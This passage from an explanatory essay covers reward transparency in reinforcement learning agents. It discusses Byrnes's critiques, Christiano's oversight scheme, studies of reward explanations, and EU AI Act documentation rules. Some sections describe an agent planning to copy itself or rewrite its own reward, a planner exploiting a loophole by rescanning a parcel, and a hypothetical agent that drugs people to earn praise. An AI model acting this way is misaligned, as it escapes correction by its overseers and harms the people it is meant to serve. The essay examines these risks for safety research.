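The controller takes action a first and then searches for the best later actions. ℓ is the cost of each predicted step, where xₜ is the state and uₜ is the action, and V is the estimated cost after the last step. A separate dynamics model predicts the states, and constraints rule out forbidden ones. Developers can fix or change each part individually.

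Banker and Mesbah (2025), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control*, recommend using model-based controllers as policies and tuning them by model-free reinforcement learning. They expect the controllers' explicit parts to help explain the agent's decisions, and the tuning to compensate for errors in the models. Their perspective paper does not test whether the resulting agents are safer.

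Tuning could also make the cost misleading to read. On the wet floor, turning left is worth 8.82, but a model that leaves out the slipping predicts 9. Training could remove the difference by adding a cost of 0.18 to left turns. The controller would then value the turn correctly, but an auditor would find a penalty that no designer intended. To avoid this, developers could keep the cost fixed and tune only the dynamics model.

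### Byrnes on where an agent's desires are

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies a possible future AI that would work like the human brain. He expects it to be a model-based agent with an actor and a critic. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that such an agent would judge its plans by learned values, and the reward function would only update those values afterwards.

His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would give a high reward for taking it, but the person has learned to value staying free of addiction and acts on that value instead. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the drug's rewarding effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values.

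An auditor who reads the reward function may therefore not learn what the agent will try to do. A correction may also come too late. If the agent's values favour a plan to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its reward, the reward function can penalise the plan only after the agent has carried it out.

The argument depends on how the planner works. LeCun's planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to predicted states, so it can use the written objective to reject a bad plan in advance if the harm appears within the planning horizon. Beyond that horizon, the planner relies on the critic's learned estimates, and Byrnes's concern applies. It also applies to MuZero, whose search ends in learned values. Byrnes's evidence comes mainly from people, since nobody has yet built the kind of agent he describes.

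Training the values to match the reward more closely would reduce this problem, but the agent would also learn to exploit the reward's mistakes. Byrnes says he has no neat solution.

### A better planner with the wrong objective

Byrnes also criticises LeCun's proposal in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost to make a powerful agent care about people or remain under their control. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests rewarding the agent for human company, praise and joy. Byrnes imagines training a network to recognise these in video and using it as part of the cost. An agent could then score well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they constantly thanked it.

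A capable planner makes such mistakes more dangerous because it searches for plans that score well, including those that score well only because of a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 whenever it scans a parcel at L, and nobody considered that it could scan the same parcel twice. It can take the parcel out and bring it back in three moves, then scan it again on the fourth. A planner that looks two moves ahead finds no further reward and leaves the parcel at L, but one that looks four moves ahead finds a reward worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 and starts carrying the parcel in and out.

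Model-free agents exploit mistakes too, but they usually have to come across the behaviour during training, where developers might notice it. A planner could find it for the first time in the warehouse. But developers with a separate objective can run a strong planner against it in simulation and fix the loopholes it finds. This helps only if the simulator has the same loopholes as the real world.

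### Making model-free agents safe instead

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2017 that developers might make model-free agents safe without an explicit objective inside them. His plan starts with a trustworthy human overseer and repeats three steps:

1. Learn a reward function from the overseer's judgements and use it to train an agent that is less capable than the overseer but much faster.
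2. Make the training robust, so that the agent stays well-intentioned in unfamiliar situations, even if it is sometimes incompetent there.
3. Give the overseer many copies of the agent as assistants. A person with an hour to decide might consult the agent thousands of times. This slower but more capable team becomes the overseer for the next agent.

If every overseer produces a well-intentioned agent, and every such agent helps form a well-intentioned team, the final agent should be well-intentioned too. But small risks can build up. If each round had an independent 1% chance of failure, twenty rounds would all succeed only about 82% of the time.

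Christiano thought the basic strategy had perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually working for the best model-free agents. He hadn't formalised its two main claims, and he considered robustness the largest technical uncertainty. The CoinRun agents illustrate the robustness problem, since they learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. He also thought model-based agents that plan extensively would probably be an obstacle for the wider programme, and left them for separate work.

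His plan still uses an explicit reward during training, so an auditor could query it then. The finished agent acts without using that reward, and its safety depends on training having produced the right behaviour. The agent in LeCun's design evaluates its objective before every action, so its safety depends on the objective, the world model and the critic all being right about plans that nobody has tried before.

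## Does seeing the reward help people judge when to trust an agent?

Whatever design developers choose, someone has to decide when to rely on the agent. Showing that person the reward could have two effects that are easy to confuse. It could make them trust the agent more, or it could help them rely on the agent when it is likely to be right and step in when it isn't.

Suppose a warehouse supervisor accepts or rejects each of a delivery robot's routes, and at first accepts 70% of the good routes and 70% of the bad ones. If seeing a chart of the robot's rewards raises both figures to 90%, the supervisor trusts the robot more but is no better at telling good routes from bad. If acceptance instead rises to 95% for good routes and falls to 20% for bad ones, the chart has helped the supervisor judge when to trust the robot.

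Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, say it is widely accepted that explanations can induce trust. That trust does harm if the agent is unreliable. Glanois and colleagues point out that trust also depends on factors that have little to do with understanding, such as how much risk a person will tolerate. The best evidence would therefore be what people do with good and bad agents, but most studies of reward explanations measure how well people understand the agent.

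### Splitting Q-values into reasons

A Q-value shows how much an agent prefers an action but not why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the reasons apart. The designer divides the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The components' Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the components c

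Suppose the delivery robot's 10 for unloading at L consists of 11 for the parcel's value, 3 for punctuality and −4 for energy, while the 8 at R consists of 7, 2 and −1. With the discount factor at 0.9, the robot's values at the junction are:

| Component | Left | Right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel value | 9.9 | 6.3 | +3.6 |
| Punctuality | 2.7 | 1.8 | +0.9 |
| Energy | −3.6 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
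| Total | 9.0 | 7.2 | +1.8 |

A supervisor can now see that the robot goes left even though that takes more energy. A table with a dozen components would be hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute a shorter explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here parcel value alone is enough, because its advantage of 3.6 is larger than the total disadvantage of 2.7.

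The components of a Q-value are only informative if they are all calculated for the same future behaviour. The learning rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend updates every component using the next action with the highest total value, and they prove that a table of such values converges to the correct ones. An older method, HRA, calculates each component as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component. In a grid world with gold and treasure, an HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept driving into a wall. Collecting the treasure would have ended the episode, while hitting the wall appeared to leave both the gold and the treasure available. The separate values revealed this contradiction, which a single Q-value would have hidden.

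When an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft was near the landing site, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined its choices, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. Exact potential shaping would add the same amount to every action's Q-value in a given state, so large differences in the shaping components across actions are a warning that the shaping could change the best policy or that the learned values are wrong.

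These were demonstrations by experts who knew what to look for. Decomposition also has to happen during training, so an auditor can't add it to a finished agent that learned from a single combined reward.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested decomposed values on 124 people who had not studied AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, in which it chose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did. One group saw only this, while another also saw bars showing the agent's Q-values for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw saliency maps for those values, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps.

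At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. The reported test statistics imply that this difference accounts for about 12% of the variation in the two groups' scores. Seeing reward bars, with or without saliency maps, accounts for about 5% of the variation across all participants. Seeing saliency maps accounts for about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

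The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random, but it no longer attacked them after training. Only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars noticed that the expected penalties were too large, and nobody without the bars did. Someone who trusted the bars might also have expected the trained agent to attack friendly units.

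Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. At two decision points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three others, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. One participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

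A supervisor deciding when to trust an agent has to predict its next action, and a good account of the agent's general motives may not be enough for that. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined decomposed values, which split the agent's expected reward into its components, with clips of the agent in important situations. The decomposed values were generally more useful than the clips for working out agents' priorities, but the clips added to people's understanding when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

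### How much of the reward to show

The simplest way to explain a reward is to show it, for example as a list of features and their weights. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many kinds of explanation for rewards of different complexity. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Showing all or nearly all of the reward also increased the effort.

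Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective kind of explanation. For complex rewards, they also reduced people's workload, and people rated them more favourably. A designer might combine the robot's penalties for noise, bumps and blocked doorways into one called "disturbance". The supervisor would then have less to remember, but couldn't tell from the explanation whether the robot would rather make a noise or block a door. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports that the right grouping depends on the task and the user.

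Sanneman's thesis also tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's. The results separated into two parts: whether the person had the right features and weights, and whether their idea of the reward would lead to the same behaviour. A supervisor who knows that the energy penalty at L is 4 but hasn't worked out which way the robot will turn could do well on the first and badly on the second. Anyone deciding whether to let the robot continue mainly needs the second.

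### Accepting or rejecting a learned reward

People could also use explanations to approve a reward before an agent trains on it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud et al.) describes a procedure for this. The agent gives its reward for a situation and lists how much each feature contributed, and a tester accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the agent explains a different reward that also fits its training data, and the tester picks the better explanation. The agent then updates its reward and the test begins again.

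A self-driving car might learn from recordings in which dogs always appear with their owners. In an illustration from *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, the car's explanation gives a weight of 0.5 to a pedestrian with dogs but only 0.15 to dogs. A tester can see from these weights that the car might not stop for a dog without its owner, even though no recording includes that situation.

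In theory, each choice between two explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of them. This assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the explanations are random and that the tester is always right.

Mahmud and colleagues tried the procedure in five small environments. Here are the average rewards that the resulting policies earned in three of them, using choices between pairs of explanations:

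| Explanations used | Stopping for people and dogs | Avoiding lava | Avoiding water |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.33 |
| Contributions with a plus or minus sign | −2.01 | −2.50 | 2.00 |
| Saliency maps, without signs | −15.6 | −5.50 | 2.00 |
| Best possible, using the true reward | −2.00 | −2.50 | 2.00 |

Explanations that showed whether each feature raised or lowered the reward brought the policies very close to the best possible result. Without that information, the car did much worse than if nobody had checked its reward. A saliency map can show that dogs matter a great deal to the reward, but not whether the car gains or loses reward by stopping for them. A tester could therefore approve an explanation that looks right and become more confident in a worse reward.

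Mahmud and colleagues say this kind of checking suits people who aren't experts, but they report no experiment with human testers. Real testers would also make mistakes, and the theory assumes they make none.

### A robot that names what it doesn't know

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested people as teachers rather than supervisors. Its method looks for features that vary a lot between a person's demonstrations, which suggests that the person either didn't care about them or wasn't paying attention to them. The robot then asks for more demonstrations and names the feature it is unsure about.

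Twelve participants guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. They knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after the robot named the uncertain feature.

When the robot named the feature, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test movements. Quality fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. But the learning algorithm also gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, which is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. Without the extra weight, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting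 to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

People who tried to diagnose the robot's reward by watching it often misidentified the neglected feature. Yet five participants preferred watching, five preferred the explanation, and two preferred no guidance. Mental workload didn't differ significantly either. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show whether people would notice if it confidently named the wrong one.

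### Explanations that mislead

Research on other kinds of explanation gives more reason to test for misplaced confidence. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing agents and found that their interpretations of the maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those with experiments. In a large study of people working with AI agents, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, but shortcomings in confidence scores.

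Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, found that the type of explanation affected how often people followed an agent when it was wrong, which is close to a measure of misplaced trust. Some participants also strongly preferred explanations that the overall results didn't favour, so asking people which explanation they like is not a safe way to choose one.

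None of these three studies tested explanations of a reward. A direct test would include competent agents, agents with a faulty reward, and agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the CoinRun agents. Half the participants would see each agent's reward, and all participants would decide when to let each agent act. Seeing the reward should help people reject the agents with faulty rewards, but it might make them more willing to rely on the agents that learned the wrong goal.

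### Reward Reports

Regulators and customers usually can't watch an agent's reward bars as it acts, so they rely on documents. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed a format for these in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report states what a system is meant to optimise, why its designers chose that objective, how they measure it and which failures they know about. It also describes the environment, the people the system affects and the tests it has passed.

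Designers are meant to update the report as the system changes. They say in advance what would trigger a review, and they log each change to the reward and the reasons for it. For the delivery robot, they might write that they raised the reward at R from 6 to 8 because parcels were piling up at L. If the robot later started to overuse R, an auditor would know to check that change. The log would also record the kind of trial-and-error tuning that Knox and colleagues found in the design of rewards for self-driving cars.

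Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for several systems, including MuZero and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The examples show what a report could contain, but not whether reading one helps people judge when to rely on a system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 11 and Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Among other things, the documentation must explain "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter. The provider keeps it for the authorities and doesn't have to publish it.

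High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring and education, and some that are part of products already covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Annex XI has a similar requirement for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

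Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A statement of the objective could encourage that tendency, because "designed to optimise for" describes what the provider intended, which may differ from what the system learned. The designers of the CoinRun agents could truthfully have written "collecting the coin", although the agents learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training.

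If the system has an explicit reward, an authority with access to it can compare the provider's statement about what the system optimises for with how the reward behaves. For example, if a provider writes that its hiring assistant optimises for relevant experience, an inspector could give the reward model two assessments that differ only in the candidate's name and see whether the scores differ.

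The statement is harder to check for a model trained by direct preference optimisation. Its provider could truthfully write that training made the preferred answers more probable, but this describes the method, not the qualities the judges preferred. The annexes require descriptions of a system rather than its weights, so an inspector might not have the two models needed to calculate implicit rewards. The inspector could learn more about what the judges preferred by examining their comparisons.
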